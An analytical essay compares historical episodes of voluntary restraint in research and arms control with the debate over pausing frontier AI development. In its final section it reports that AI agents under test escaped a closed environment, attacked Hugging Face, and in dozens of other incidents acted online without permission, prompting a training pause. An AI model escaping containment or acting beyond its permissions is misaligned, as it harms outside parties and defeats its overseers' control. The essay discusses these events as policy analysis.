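In July 1974, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues published *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, which asked scientists throughout the world to defer two types of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would link DNA from animal viruses to DNA that can copy itself in bacteria. The deferral would last until researchers had evaluated the hazards better or found ways to stop the new molecules from spreading. The signatories also wanted an international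 meeting early the next year. They admitted that their concern rested on "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that some worthwhile experiments would have to wait. Cohen and Boyer, who had the most to gain from continuing, were among the eleven who signed.

The signatories had also told their competitors in advance. *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* describes how two signatories presented the recommendations at meetings in Belgium and New York that May and June, and European biologists immediately asked their own organisation to consider the problem. Many scientists protested when the letter appeared, but everyone observed the halt, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*.

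In February 1975 about 150 scientists met for four days at the Asilomar conference centre in California, with several lawyers and 16 journalists. Most of the scientists agreed that recombinant DNA research should resume under strict rules. *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* (Ornes, 2026) quotes the historian Luis Campos describing the meeting as "incredibly messy and human", though people often remember it as a model of scientific responsibility. Eminent biologists argued on both sides, and by Campos's account they started on guidelines only after the lawyers brought up liability.

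The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued the rules in the summer of 1976. They assigned each type of experiment a level of physical containment, from P1, which required ordinary good practice, to P4, which required airlocks and a shower on the way out. They also set a level of biological containment. At the middle level, researchers had to use bacteria so weakened that only one in 100 million should survive outside the laboratory.

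Several things made it easy to pause recombinant DNA research. The field was small and its members knew each other. NIH paid for the vast majority of the work and could withdraw the money, so the rules had force although Congress never turned them into law. The strictest part of the halt lasted only seven months. Hardly anyone was selling anything yet. Stanford applied for a patent on the technique in November 1974, and Herbert Boyer co-founded Genentech, the first big company in the field, in 1976. Discipline slipped a little once researchers were competing. In 1977, a San Francisco group trying to clone the rat insulin gene used a plasmid before NIH had certified it, and later destroyed the clones.

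The 1976 rules included a procedure for changing them. Within a few years, experience suggested that the dangers were minimal, and NIH relaxed the rules in stages. James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, came to think it had been a mistake. Berg thought the early caution had reassured the public and helped the work go forward. The feared harm never appeared, so the halt probably did not prevent a disaster. But nobody knew that in 1974, and finding out delayed the work only briefly.

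### Ozone-depleting chemicals

In 1974, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) would drift into the upper atmosphere and destroy the ozone that protects life from ultraviolet light. CFCs were cheap, stable chemicals that manufacturers put in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. DuPont, the largest producer, promised in 1975 to stop making them if reputable evidence showed that they endangered health by destroying ozone. It did not decide that the evidence was good enough until 1988, thirteen years later.

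After the United States banned CFCs from most spray cans in 1978, DuPont held that further rules should wait for more research. It argued in a 1986 statement that there seemed to be time to learn more "without harm to health or to the environment", because the theory of ozone depletion predicted only gradual damage, scientists expected answers fairly soon, and world production was not growing. This argument for waiting was specific and better than most, but CFCs stay in the atmosphere for decades, so nobody could take back what factories released in the meantime. *Du Pont*, a hostile case study by Greenpeace, says that the company suspended its search for alternatives once Ronald Reagan took office, because it no longer expected political pressure. If so, DuPont may have made its own position harder to abandon.

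In March 1985 governments signed the Vienna Convention, in which they agreed to cooperate on research but did not commit to any cuts. Two months later British scientists reported that ozone over Antarctica was falling steeply every spring. No model had predicted this "ozone hole". According to Montague's *DuPont Now Favors Controls on Chemicals Harming Earth's Ozone*, DuPont came out in favour of worldwide limits in September 1986, and a spokesman cited the new findings, including a 40% drop in ozone over the South Pole.

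DuPont also had commercial reasons to support a treaty. Congress and the Environmental Protection Agency might have imposed limits on American producers but not European ones, while a treaty would bind DuPont's competitors as well. In 1987 the company was still telling Congress that no crisis demanded "unilateral regulation". Falkner (2005) argues that firms like DuPont helped to make the ozone rules because they largely decided which new technologies would exist.

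Diplomats agreed on the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, before scientists had settled what caused the Antarctic ozone hole. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Food Package Industry to Cut Ozone Threat*, countries would freeze CFCs at 1986 levels by mid-1990, cut them by 20% by mid-1994 and by another 30% by mid-1999. Developing countries got ten extra years. Members also agreed to stop buying CFCs from countries that stayed out, and to review the limits regularly.

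People usually explain this success by alarm, substitutes or the trade measures, and the events of March 1988 help to distinguish between these explanations. On 4 March DuPont's chairman, Richard Heckert, wrote to senators that the company stood by its 1975 promise but that the evidence did not yet call for dramatic cuts. On 15 March a scientific panel led by NASA reported that ozone had also thinned over the populated north, and that CFCs were very probably behind the Antarctic hole. On 24 March DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs altogether. Substitutes cannot explain the timing, because no new one was invented between the letter and the announcement. The Los Angeles Times' *Phase-Out of CFCs Poses Challenge to Chemical Industry* reported that, according to company officials, replacements for the main uses were at least five years away.

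Substitutes help explain why DuPont could afford the decision. The company led the search for them, and a phase-out would force customers in a market worth $2.7 billion a year to buy something new. Substitutes also explain why makers of spray cans and foam food packaging, who could switch at little cost, did so early, while refrigeration took longer. The trade measures mattered more to governments than to DuPont, because a country that stayed outside the treaty would lose customers and supplies. Their separate effect is hard to measure because most countries joined before anyone had to penalize them.

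The Montreal Protocol's first limits were too weak to save the ozone layer, but the parties used its reviews to tighten them. In 1990 they agreed to end CFC production by 2000 and set up a fund to help poorer countries, and in 1992 the richer countries brought their deadline forward to 1996. *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances* (2018) credits the protocol with halting 99% of world production of such chemicals.

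### Research that makes pathogens more dangerous

In one kind of gain-of-function research, biologists deliberately make viruses more harmful or more contagious to learn which natural strains might cause a pandemic. In 2012 two groups announced that they had made H5N1 bird flu spread through the air between ferrets. Akst's *Moratorium on Gain-of-Function Research* notes that the uproar led to a halt of about a year in H5N1 research.

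The next halt followed accidents in 2014, when staff at federal laboratories mishandled anthrax and bird flu. None of them had been trying to make a germ more dangerous, but NIH's *Funding Pause for Certain Types of Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2014) gives the accidents as the reason for reconsidering such experiments. On 17 October that year, the government stopped new funding for work likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful to mammals or more contagious among them through the air. It asked researchers who were already funded to pause voluntarily. Agency heads could make exceptions for urgent public health or security needs.

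This pause on gain-of-function funding had no set end date and would last until the government adopted a new policy. The U.S. Government (2014) hoped to do that in less than a year, with six months for advice and three for drafting. The pause lasted three years and two months. NIH's *Notice Announcing the Removal of the Funding Pause for Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2017) lifted it on 19 December 2017 and replaced it with a review, in which a panel of officials from several disciplines would examine risky proposals before NIH funded them. Anyone who fears that a short pause will turn into a long one can fairly cite this example, but officials did end the pause once they had met their condition.

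The covid-19 pandemic revived the argument, because some people suspect that the virus came from a laboratory, although others think the evidence points to animals. In May 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to suspend dangerous gain-of-function work and write a stricter policy. *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) followed on 20 July. Agencies may no longer fund seven kinds of experiment if they could seriously harm society. These include making a pathogen more transmissible, helping it resist treatment and recreating an extinct one. An independent board reviews borderline proposals, and violators can lose federal research money for up to five years. The ban does not cover privately funded laboratories, and extending it to them would require a new law.

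Many scientists think the new definitions are too vague. Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site, reports that 40 projects suspended in 2025 remain on hold and that about half concern tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. It quotes the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long wanted tighter control of this research, as saying that the policy could prove too lax or too strict. In CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, a spokesman for the American Society for Microbiology said that the country should invest in safe facilities and training instead of risking a ban on useful work. The 2014 pause covered three groups of viruses and two properties, so most researchers could tell whether it applied to them. Under the 2026 policy, they must judge the possible consequences for society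 before they apply for a grant.

### Mirror-image bacteria

Many of the molecules in living things could exist in two mirror-image forms, like a left and a right hand, but life uses only one. All known organisms build their proteins from left-handed amino acids and their DNA from right-handed units. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite form of every such molecule. Nobody has made one, and by most estimates the ability to do so is ten to thirty years away.

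In December 2024, 38 scientists urged that nobody ever try to make mirror bacteria, whose molecules would be mirror images of those in ordinary life. *Confronting the unprecedented risks of mirror life*, by Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, argued that immune systems recognise invaders largely by the shape of their molecules, so they might fail to notice mirror bacteria. The viruses and microbes that keep ordinary bacteria in check might also be unable to attack them. Mirror bacteria could live on nutrients that have no mirror-image form, and might spread through many ecosystems and kill a large share of plant and animal species, including people. The scientists recommended that funders refuse to support attempts to make mirror bacteria and that governments consider monitoring sales of some ingredients, but they wanted no new restrictions on mirror molecules for drugs. They would change their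 minds if "compelling evidence" showed that mirror life was not extraordinarily dangerous, which puts the burden of proof on anyone who wants to make it.

Some of these scientists had been working towards mirror cells. In 2019 a workshop of about 30 biologists and ethicists recommended the idea to the US National Science Foundation, which granted $4 million for it. Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota shared that grant. John Glass, who attended, told Ornes that no immunologist was there and that everybody thought the idea was "cool". Kevin Esvelt of MIT began to study the dangers with money from a charitable foundation, and in 2022 he told the microbiologist David Relman about his worries, hoping to hear that he was wrong. Relman hoped so too, and asked other specialists. By early 2024 a larger group was trying, without success, to disprove the danger.

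Chemists pointed out in 1992 that mirror organisms would be immune to attack from normal life, but hardly anyone followed this up because making one seemed impossible. Restraint on mirror organisms came early relative to the technology, but only after the prospect had become realistic enough for someone to fund a proper study, long after the first warning.

The Alfred P. Sloan Foundation and Renaissance Philanthropy announced fairly quickly that they would not fund research that leads to mirror organisms. UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary worldwide moratorium, and WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) described a "window of opportunity" to act before anyone can create such organisms. The American pathogen policy of July 2026 also bars federal funding for creating them.

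No country is known to have made the work illegal, and major scientific bodies had not declared a moratorium as of February, when *Danger in the mirror* (Ireland, 2026) surveyed the field. Sana Zakaria of the research institute RAND Europe told Ireland that many of the people involved feel it is too early to act. "But what are the signs it's too early?" Zakaria asked, and proposed that they agree on which developments should trigger a rule and who should watch for them. Adamala says in Noema's *The Doomsday Organism* that scientists usually act after something has happened, and that in this case that would be too late.

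Early action was possible mainly because it meant giving up so little. The J. Craig Venter Institute's *Risks of mirror bacteria* calls interest in such bacteria "currently academic" and identifies no beneficial use for them, since chemists can make mirror molecules without them. No company sells anything that depends on them. The danger was also unusually easy to foresee, because it follows from well-known facts about how molecules fit together. Collingridge's dilemma is much weaker when people can work out the harm from existing knowledge.

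Scientists agree less about restraint when it would mean giving up something useful. The main dispute is about mirror ribosomes, the machinery that would assemble mirror proteins. Adamala and others would draw the line at making them, because the remaining steps to a living mirror cell would be fairly simple. Ting Zhu, whose laboratory in China makes mirror molecules, replies that such ribosomes could produce useful drugs and that mirror organisms lie "far beyond the reach of present-day science". Zhu's objection has some force against a ban on the ribosomes, which would sacrifice a real benefit, but much less against a ban on the organisms, because people lose less by giving up something more distant. Immunologists also have some unanswered questions, many of which researchers can test with mirror molecules alone.

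Nobody yet knows whether this restraint will last. So far scientists have given up a plan, and their restraint will be tested if someone becomes able to carry out the plan.

### Is AI too valuable for this?

One objection is that these scientists and companies gave up less than AI companies would have to. CFCs brought in only about 2% of DuPont's sales, so it could drop them and remain one of the world's largest chemical companies. A company that sells only frontier AI has no other business to rely on. Governments also did not expect gene splicing or refrigerants to decide a war, and when Soviet leaders did see a military use for biology, they signed a ban and secretly broke it. Examples of restraint by scientists are therefore weak evidence of how rivals will act when they believe that the winner of a race will dominate the loser.

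The objection is weaker as a reason for delay, since the stakes were low partly because of the timing. Gene splicing had almost no investors in 1974, but by 1980 it was an industry, and a halt would have met far more resistance. Collingridge called this entrenchment. AI as a whole is already entrenched, but there may still be kinds of AI development that no business depends on yet, and those would be the easiest to give up.

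These methods of control only partly carry over to AI. NIH could enforce rules without a law because it paid for the research, whereas private investors pay for most frontier AI. Control over compute might give governments similar leverage. A few firms make the most advanced chips, and governments could deny those chips to developers outside an agreement, much as Montreal Protocol members refused to trade in CFCs with outsiders. That would work only if the countries that control the chip supply agreed among themselves.

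Forbidding a step that people can recognise also helps. Berg's group named only two types of experiment, and the mirror-life group would ban mirror organisms but allow mirror molecules. Drafters of a limit on AI would have to find an equally clear line, perhaps around some forms of recursive self-improvement, or they might face complaints like those about the 2026 pathogen policy. They need not get the strictness right at first, though. NIH loosened its rules when the danger proved small, and the parties to the Montreal Protocol tightened theirs when the danger to the ozone layer proved large.

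Biologists could also keep learning during a halt by testing weakened bacteria or exposing immune cells to mirror proteins, without doing the experiment they feared. According to Amodei, AI researchers had no similar way to learn during a halt in 2023 but have one now.

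## Does restraint need calm, or does it follow crises?

Officials who put off arms limits have often said that relations with the rival must improve first. Others expect governments to accept limits only after something has frightened them. In *Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy*, Egel and Vaynman (2021) reject the first view, writing that rivals have reached agreements in good times and bad, and that "there is no perfect moment for arms control".

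### Sixteen attempts at restraint

The table below covers twelve attempts to limit weapons and four to limit research or industry. "Cost pressure" means pressure to save money by stopping, and "first move" means that one side stopped something before reaching an agreement. Many of the entries are judgement calls.

| Case | Relations | Recent shock | Cost pressure | Ability to check | Perceived balance | First move | Outcome |
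|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | Rivals, not enemies | First World War | High | Good | United States likely to win a race | None | Agreed, ended 1936 |
| Baruch Plan, 1946 | Worsening | Atomic bombing of Japan | Low | Poor without inspectors | American monopoly | None | Failed |
| Hydrogen bomb test ban, 1952 | Hostile | Soviet atomic test, Korean War | Low | Good | United States ahead but unsure of it | None | Never proposed to Moscow |
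| Nuclear test moratorium, 1958 | Tense | Fallout from a 1954 test | Low | Good above ground, weak below | United States slightly ahead | Soviet Union stopped testing | Kept until 1961 |
| Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1963 | Improving | Cuban missile crisis | Low | Good for the banned tests | United States ahead | United States stopped atmospheric tests | Agreed, underground tests continued |
| Ban on missiles with several warheads, 1970 | Improving | Invasion of Czechoslovakia | Some | Good until testing ended | United States ahead | None | Failed |
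| Missile agreements, 1972 | Improving | None | Some | Good, by satellite | Roughly equal | None | Agreed, defence treaty ended 2002 |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Improving | Sheep deaths in Utah | Low | Very poor | Americans saw little value in the weapon | United States gave it up | Agreed, Soviet Union cheated |
| SALT II, 1979 | Worsening | Invasion of Afghanistan | Low | Mostly good, by satellite | Critics thought the Soviet Union ahead | None | Signed, never ratified |
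| Nuclear freeze, 1982–83 | Hostile | None | Some | Mixed | Reagan thought the Soviet Union ahead | None | Failed |
| INF Treaty, 1987 | Improving, though scholars disagree | Chernobyl | High for the Soviet Union | Good, with inspectors | Roughly equal in Europe | None | Agreed, ended 2019 |
| Successor to New START, 2026 | Hostile | Invasion of Ukraine | Some | Poor since inspections stopped | Equal with Russia, China growing | Russian offer only | No negotiations by December |
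| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | Competing colleagues | None | None | Good, through funders | Leaders joined in | Berg postponed experiments | Kept, then eased |
| Ozone-depleting chemicals, 1987 | Trade rivals | Ozone hole | Low | Fair | DuPont ahead on substitutes | American ban on most spray cans | Agreed, then tightened |
| Gain-of-function pause, 2014 | One government | Laboratory accidents | None | Good for funded work | Not relevant | United States acted alone | Replaced by a review in 2017 |
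| Mirror bacteria, 2024 | Colleagues | None | None | Untested | Nobody close | Researchers dropped their plans | Holding so far |

Five of the six successful attempts to limit weapons followed a recent shock, but so did five of the six failures, so the successes alone are not evidence that fear produces restraint. On a looser definition of a shock, all twelve attempts would qualify, because the Cold War rarely went four years without a crisis. Some serious scares had little effect. Weisiger credits the Cuban crisis with making the threat of nuclear war real to governments, but doubts that anyone became readier to negotiate because of the Able Archer incident of 1983, when one side's military exercise looked to the other like preparation for an attack.

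Relations separate the successes from the failures better. They were improving, or at least not hostile, in five of the six agreements, and hostile or getting worse in five of the six failures. This gives the timing objection some support, though relations can be improving without being calm, as when the test ban came nine months after the Cuban crisis. Talks can also help improve relations, as Perkovich argues, so the better relations may partly be a result of the talks.

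The INF Treaty can be classified as a product of either tension or its easing. Egel and Vaynman say the two sides negotiated it in the midst of tension. Just Security's *The End of Treaty Nostalgia*, an essay by a supporter of later nuclear treaties, says that such ambitious agreements became possible only as the Cold War was ending. The talks began in 1981, collapsed in 1983 and succeeded in 1987, so both descriptions are defensible.

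One side moved first in three of the six agreements and in none of the failures. If moving first were unrelated to success, all three cases would still fall among the agreements about one time in eleven, and a search through six columns is fairly likely to turn up a pattern that strong by chance. Governments may also stop first mainly when they lose little by stopping, as was true of the Soviet Union in 1958 and Nixon in 1969.

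A dozen hand-picked cases can therefore disprove a rule but not establish one. The 1958 moratorium refutes the claim that rivals never hold back while relations are bad, and the 1972 missile agreements refute the claim that they do so only after a fright. The cases do not show how much a thaw or a crisis changes the odds. Eleven of the twelve involve Washington and Moscow, and what happened in one affected the next. *Enemies in Agreement*, by Vaynman, counts about 225 arms control agreements since 1713, and these six are less than 3% of them. Nobody has a matching list of the limits that governments considered and dropped.

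### Ripeness

The political scientist I. William Zartman developed the best-known theory of good timing in diplomacy by studying how wars end. In *Ripeness* (2000), he argues that a conflict is ripe for negotiation when both sides believe they are in a "mutually hurting stalemate" and see a way out. In such a stalemate, neither side can escalate to victory and the deadlock hurts both. Seeing a way out means sensing that a negotiated solution exists and that the other side is willing to look for it. A recent or narrowly avoided catastrophe helps but is not essential.

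Zartman gives Angola as an example. The American diplomat Chester Crocker spent years trying to arrange the withdrawal of Cuban troops from Angola and South African troops from Namibia. In late 1987 and the first half of 1988, both sides escalated, and the fighting ended in a draw. Face-to-face talks began in London in May 1988, and an agreement followed.

Applied to weapons, the theory predicts that rivals will agree to limits when both are tired of a race that neither expects to win. This fits the missile agreements of 1972 and the failure two years earlier to ban missiles with several warheads, when the United States still expected to gain from them. It fits the Washington Naval Treaty less well, since the United States could probably have won that race. It fits the Biological Weapons Convention badly, because neither the United States nor the Soviet Union was suffering from a stalemate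 in germ weapons, and the Soviet Union signed while planning to expand its programme.

Critics call the theory circular because it is easy to say after an agreement that the moment must have been ripe. Zartman replies that researchers can look for signs of ripeness beforehand, both in what leaders say about pain and deadlock and in evidence such as casualties. The theory covers only the start of negotiations. Ripeness is necessary for talks to begin but does not guarantee that they succeed. Zartman also admits that the theory cannot predict when a ripe moment will come, and that pain sometimes makes people more determined to resist.

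A mediator can misuse the idea as an excuse for inaction. In June 1991 the American secretary of state, James Baker, visited Belgrade and reported that there would be no serious talks about Yugoslavia's future until all the parties had "a greater sense of urgency and danger". Richard Holbrooke, who negotiated the end of the Bosnian war four years later, called this "a crucial misreading". Zartman (2001), in *The Timing of Peace Initiatives*, argues that an unripe moment does not excuse outsiders from acting. They can open channels, suggest ideas and point out the damage the conflict is doing.

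Zartman draws a discouraging conclusion from the theory. If pain makes people negotiate, then preventing a conflict early is hard, and the way to make one ripe for negotiation is to make it worse. This is a poor plan for any technology whose first disaster might be very large.

### Policy windows

John Kingdon, who studied how issues reach the American government's agenda, offered an explanation that does not depend on anyone being in pain. In Kingdon (1984), *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies*, problems, solutions and people move through government largely independently of one another. People often promote a solution because it serves their interests, for example by expanding their office, and then look for a problem to attach it to. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) traces this idea to a 1972 article that described organisations partly as "solutions looking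 for issues to which they might be an answer".

Policy changes when three streams meet: people notice a problem, a workable proposal exists, and politicians have the motive and opportunity to adopt it. Kingdon called such a moment a policy window, and most windows close before anyone uses them. Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) explain that somebody may need to prepare the solution in advance, because officials often can't design one before attention moves to another problem.

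On this account, a shock will produce a limit only where a proposal and political support already exist. The ozone agreement fits well, because news of the ozone hole came just after governments had signed a convention they could build on, and DuPont soon dropped its opposition. In the hydrogen bomb case, no limit followed, because Bush's panel had a problem and a proposal but almost no support among senior officials.

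The theory explains agreements between enemies less well, because a window must open in both capitals at once. A government that controls the press may also be able to prevent a window from opening. The Soviet cover-up at Sverdlovsk, for example, prevented a scandal that might have ended the biological weapons programme. The theory also doesn't explain the case of mirror bacteria well, because researchers gave up their plans to make them without any accident.

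Kingdon's theory is popular partly because it is loose. DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis, in *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, found 334 English-language articles that applied it between 2014 and 2022, about two-thirds of them on health, governance or the environment. They report complaints that scholars define Kingdon's terms in different ways. This looseness also lets a determined supporter explain any failure by saying that one of the streams was missing.

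### Doubt about a rival

Jane Vaynman, who worked with Coe on the model of cheating and inspection, concludes that doubt about a rival can help bring about restraint. In *Enemies in Agreement*, the main source of this doubt is domestic political volatility, meaning a change of leader, a reshuffled cabinet or public unrest that might alter a country's foreign policy. Such events make observers abroad less sure that their beliefs about the country still hold.

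The effect of new doubt depends on what the rivals believed before. In what political scientists call a security dilemma, rivals arm because each fears the other's weapons. When that fear is mild and each side expects the other to hold back, informal understandings are enough. If they begin to doubt this, they write the understanding down and exchange some information, which Vaynman calls hedging. When each side is sure the other would cheat, they sign nothing. If they begin to doubt that, an agreement becomes worth trying, but only with strict monitoring, which she calls risking.

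An invented example shows how risking works. Suppose a government gains 10 from a deal if its rival complies and loses 20 if the rival cheats. Inspections are expensive and reveal secrets, so they reduce the gain to 7, but they also reduce the loss to 5. If the government puts the chance of cheating at 90%, it would lose 3.8 on average even with inspections, so it refuses. Then a new leader takes power in the rival state, and the government lowers its estimate to 55%. Without inspections it would still lose 6.5 on average, but with them it would gain 0.4. It signs the inspected deal, even though it still thinks its rival will probably cheat.

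Vaynman therefore argues that an opportunity can arise "without trust that the adversary is a good actor". Her main case is the INF Treaty. In September 1987 Reagan's advisers argued over whether the new Soviet leaders really intended to cooperate. Gorbachev's advisers had been studying Reagan's falling popularity and the Republicans' losses in the 1986 elections. Vaynman thinks the doubts on both sides probably made the treaty possible.

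Vaynman (2014), a dissertation also called *Enemies in Agreement*, tested the idea more broadly, on agreements between adversaries from 1816 to 2007. Leadership changes and public unrest each made an agreement more likely, after controlling for other influences. This is better evidence than a dozen chosen cases, but it describes an average with many exceptions. Stalin's death in 1953 brought no arms agreement. Of the three changes of leader in Moscow between 1982 and 1985, only Gorbachev's arrival led to a deal on missiles in Europe. The agreements of 1972 were made under two well-established leaders. Vaynman accepts that agreements can also occur in stable times.

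These exceptions matter for anyone waiting for a friendlier government in a rival country. On Vaynman's account, the opportunity may come before anyone knows whether the new government is friendlier, and a state that waits to be certain may miss it.

### How shocks end restraint

President Carter and Leonid Brezhnev signed SALT II, a treaty limiting long-range nuclear weapons, in June 1979, and three Senate committees held hearings on it. That December the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan. On 3 January 1980 Carter asked the Senate to delay its debate while he and Congress assessed Soviet actions and intentions. The White House (1980) said that he still thought ratification was in the national interest, but that the invasion had made consideration of the treaty "inappropriate at this time". The Senate never voted on the treaty.

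The treaty was already in trouble before the invasion. Nineteen senators had written to Carter about its terms and the shifting military balance, and he replied on 17 December in *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty Letter to 19 Members of the Senate* (Carter, 1979). In the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' oral history *Edward L. Rowny*, General Rowny recalls that the treaty had about 55 votes, well short of the two-thirds it needed, and had been "dead in the water for several months". He had opposed the treaty, which gave him reason to remember it that way. Southerland's *Delay on SALT*, a January 1980 newspaper report kept in the CIA's files, shows that people disagreed even then about whether the treaty had been failing before the invasion. Some White House officials and senators still hoped to pass it that year, but specialists told Southerland this was unlikely.

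The invasion of Afghanistan therefore ended whatever chance of ratification remained, but it also spared Carter a vote he might have lost. According to Just Security, both sides largely observed the treaty's limits until 1986, although Egel and Vaynman note that the Soviet Union broke some of its terms. If the Senate had rejected the treaty outright instead of postponing the vote, even this compliance might have been harder. The two governments also did not need to settle their dispute over Afghanistan before agreeing on weapons. They signed the INF Treaty in December 1987, while Soviet troops were still in the country.

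New START failed more slowly. The treaty took effect in 2011 and limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed long-range nuclear warheads each. In 2013 Vladimir Putin turned down President Obama's proposal to cut a further third, and talks in 2020 also failed, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START on the Brink*. Two days before the treaty was due to expire in 2021, Putin and President Biden extended it by five years, the only extension it allowed.

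By then, the covid-19 pandemic had damaged the treaty by stopping inspections in 2020. Inspectors had made up to eighteen visits a year, and the visits never resumed. Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022 and a year later stopped sharing the required data in response to American support for Ukraine. Putin later offered to keep to the limits while the two sides negotiated a new agreement, but President Trump declined. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026.

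New START did not cover China's warheads, which gave American officials a reason to want a different agreement. China had more than 600 warheads and, by the Pentagon's estimate, would have over 1,000 by 2030. Trump promised a "new, improved, and modernized Treaty" on the treaty's last day, according to *Taking a Deep Breath after the New START Treaty Expires* (Albertson, 2026). Six months later there was still no dialogue, and the Russian newspaper Kommersant (2026) wrote in a headline that the American "better" had become the enemy of the good.

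In September a Kremlin spokesman said talks should have started "yesterday" because they would need long, careful work by experts, as DeCamp (2026) reported in *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*. Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met for 80 minutes in Shenzhen on 19 November and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks. The next day a Russian deputy foreign minister said there were not yet grounds for early disarmament talks among the three countries, according to the state outlet RT (2026). Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) points out that the three, with Britain and France, have held such a dialogue on nuclear risks since 2010 without tangible results.

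The Just Security essay reaches the opposite conclusion to Egel and Vaynman. It argues that treaties follow geopolitics, and that the United States may have to build more weapons before China will negotiate, as NATO did before the INF Treaty. Vaynman answered this kind of argument in CFR's *Nukes Without Limits?* by asking why anyone would expect Russia and China not to build more in response. The INF Treaty gives the build-first view some support, but it also depended on Gorbachev. Wanting China in the next treaty was reasonable, but it did not require giving up the limits on Russia in the meantime. Those limits would have been worth less without inspections.

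### Preparation

Several successful arms limits used ideas and methods that were years old. Negotiators could finish the 1963 test ban quickly because they had five years of detection research and an American proposal from 1959. The offer that became the INF Treaty dated from 1981. Zartman observes that the parties to wars also tend to accept proposals that "have been in the air for a long time".

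The fact that successful restraint was often prepared in advance is less impressive than it looks, because somebody has usually proposed almost everything. Failed efforts were prepared too. In 1952 Bush's panel had both a proposal and a way to check it, and SALT II was a finished treaty. A small field can also sometimes improvise, as recombinant DNA scientists did when they went from a first warning to a worldwide halt in about a year.

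Preparation seems to matter mainly because it helps governments act quickly when an opportunity comes. Albertson writes that negotiating New START took almost a year, even though the two governments wanted a deal and could start from an earlier treaty. A limit on an unfamiliar technology would probably take longer, and public attention after a crisis may not last that long. Officials who paused gain-of-function funding in 2014 had no replacement policy ready, and the pause lasted far longer than they had hoped.

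Better monitoring can also change what governments are willing to sign. Egel and Vaynman describe how American and Soviet experts ran joint experiments that changed their conclusions about what instruments could reveal about nuclear tests. Countries can do such work while relations are bad, without committing to a limit.

Expertise is easier to lose. The rules for New START inspections were so detailed that they allowed each team "two rolls of adhesive tape", and the people who understood them had learned from earlier inspectors. Michael Elliott, who represented the American military chiefs in the negotiations, told CFR that this chain of teaching "has been broken now", though he thinks it can be rebuilt.

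## How have AI companies argued about when to slow down?

Leading AI companies began to pause training over safety in the summer of 2026, after their own models had alarmed them. People had been asking them to slow down since early 2023, and the head of a leading company was among the first to suggest that limits might be needed.

### The letter of 2023

In February 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, wrote in an essay called *Planning for AGI and beyond* that "at some point" it might be important for the most advanced developers to get independent reviews before training new systems, and to agree to limit how fast they increased their compute. He did not say when that point would come or how to recognise it.

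A month later the Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter called *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. The signatories quoted Altman's sentence and answered, "We agree. That point is now." They asked every AI laboratory for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, which OpenAI had released that month. The pause was to be public and verifiable and to include all the main developers, who would use the time to write shared safety rules with independent experts. If the companies could not arrange this quickly, the signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium.

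None of the leading companies stopped. In April Altman said that the letter lacked technical detail about where a pause was needed, but added that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time. In May Google announced that it was training a new model, Gemini. Elon Musk signed the letter, but in the month it appeared he registered his own AI company, xAI.

The companies had some grounds for refusing the pause that "Pause Giant AI Experiments" called for in 2023. The letter set the limit at GPT-4, but OpenAI had kept that model's training compute secret, so outsiders could not have told whether a new training run exceeded the limit. Any company that stopped would have had to take its rivals' word that they had stopped too. Amodei later gave a different reason, comparing the study of 2023's models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

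### The summer of 2026

By 2026 AI models were doing much of the work of building their successors. According to Anthropic figures cited by Fudan University, its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that the company merged into its own software in May 2026, up from less than 10% in early 2025. Engineers were also merging about eight times as much code per quarter as in 2024. Anthropic acknowledged that more code does not mean proportionally more progress, but Amodei believed that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about that summer, mainly because models were helping to build their successors.

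On 20 July OpenAI discovered that AI agents it was testing had escaped a closed environment and were attacking Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. OpenAI shut the agents down. *OpenAI pauses training a second time* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the company later acknowledged dozens of other incidents in which its agents had acted online without permission.

OpenAI announced its first pause on 18 August. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes the pause to the Hugging Face incident and to early evidence that an unreleased model called Astra might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability defined in the company's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) notes that this policy had committed OpenAI to pausing development at that level,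 and that the company had never before paused any development over safety.

OpenAI's pause was partial. For two weeks the company stopped reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward, on its latest models intended for release. It also put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold, with no end date, and kept much of its work with Astra stopped until it could meet a stricter security standard. Smaller training runs and tests continued. The new monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing needed to run the models it covered.

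It is unclear which of the two reasons mattered more. OpenAI told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". But Kahn dates the start of the two-week pause to late July. If that date is right, the pause began soon after the breach and before OpenAI decided, on 7 August, that Astra might be at the Critical level, although OpenAI may already have had some of the evidence about Astra when the pause began.

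### Coxon, Amodei and the replies

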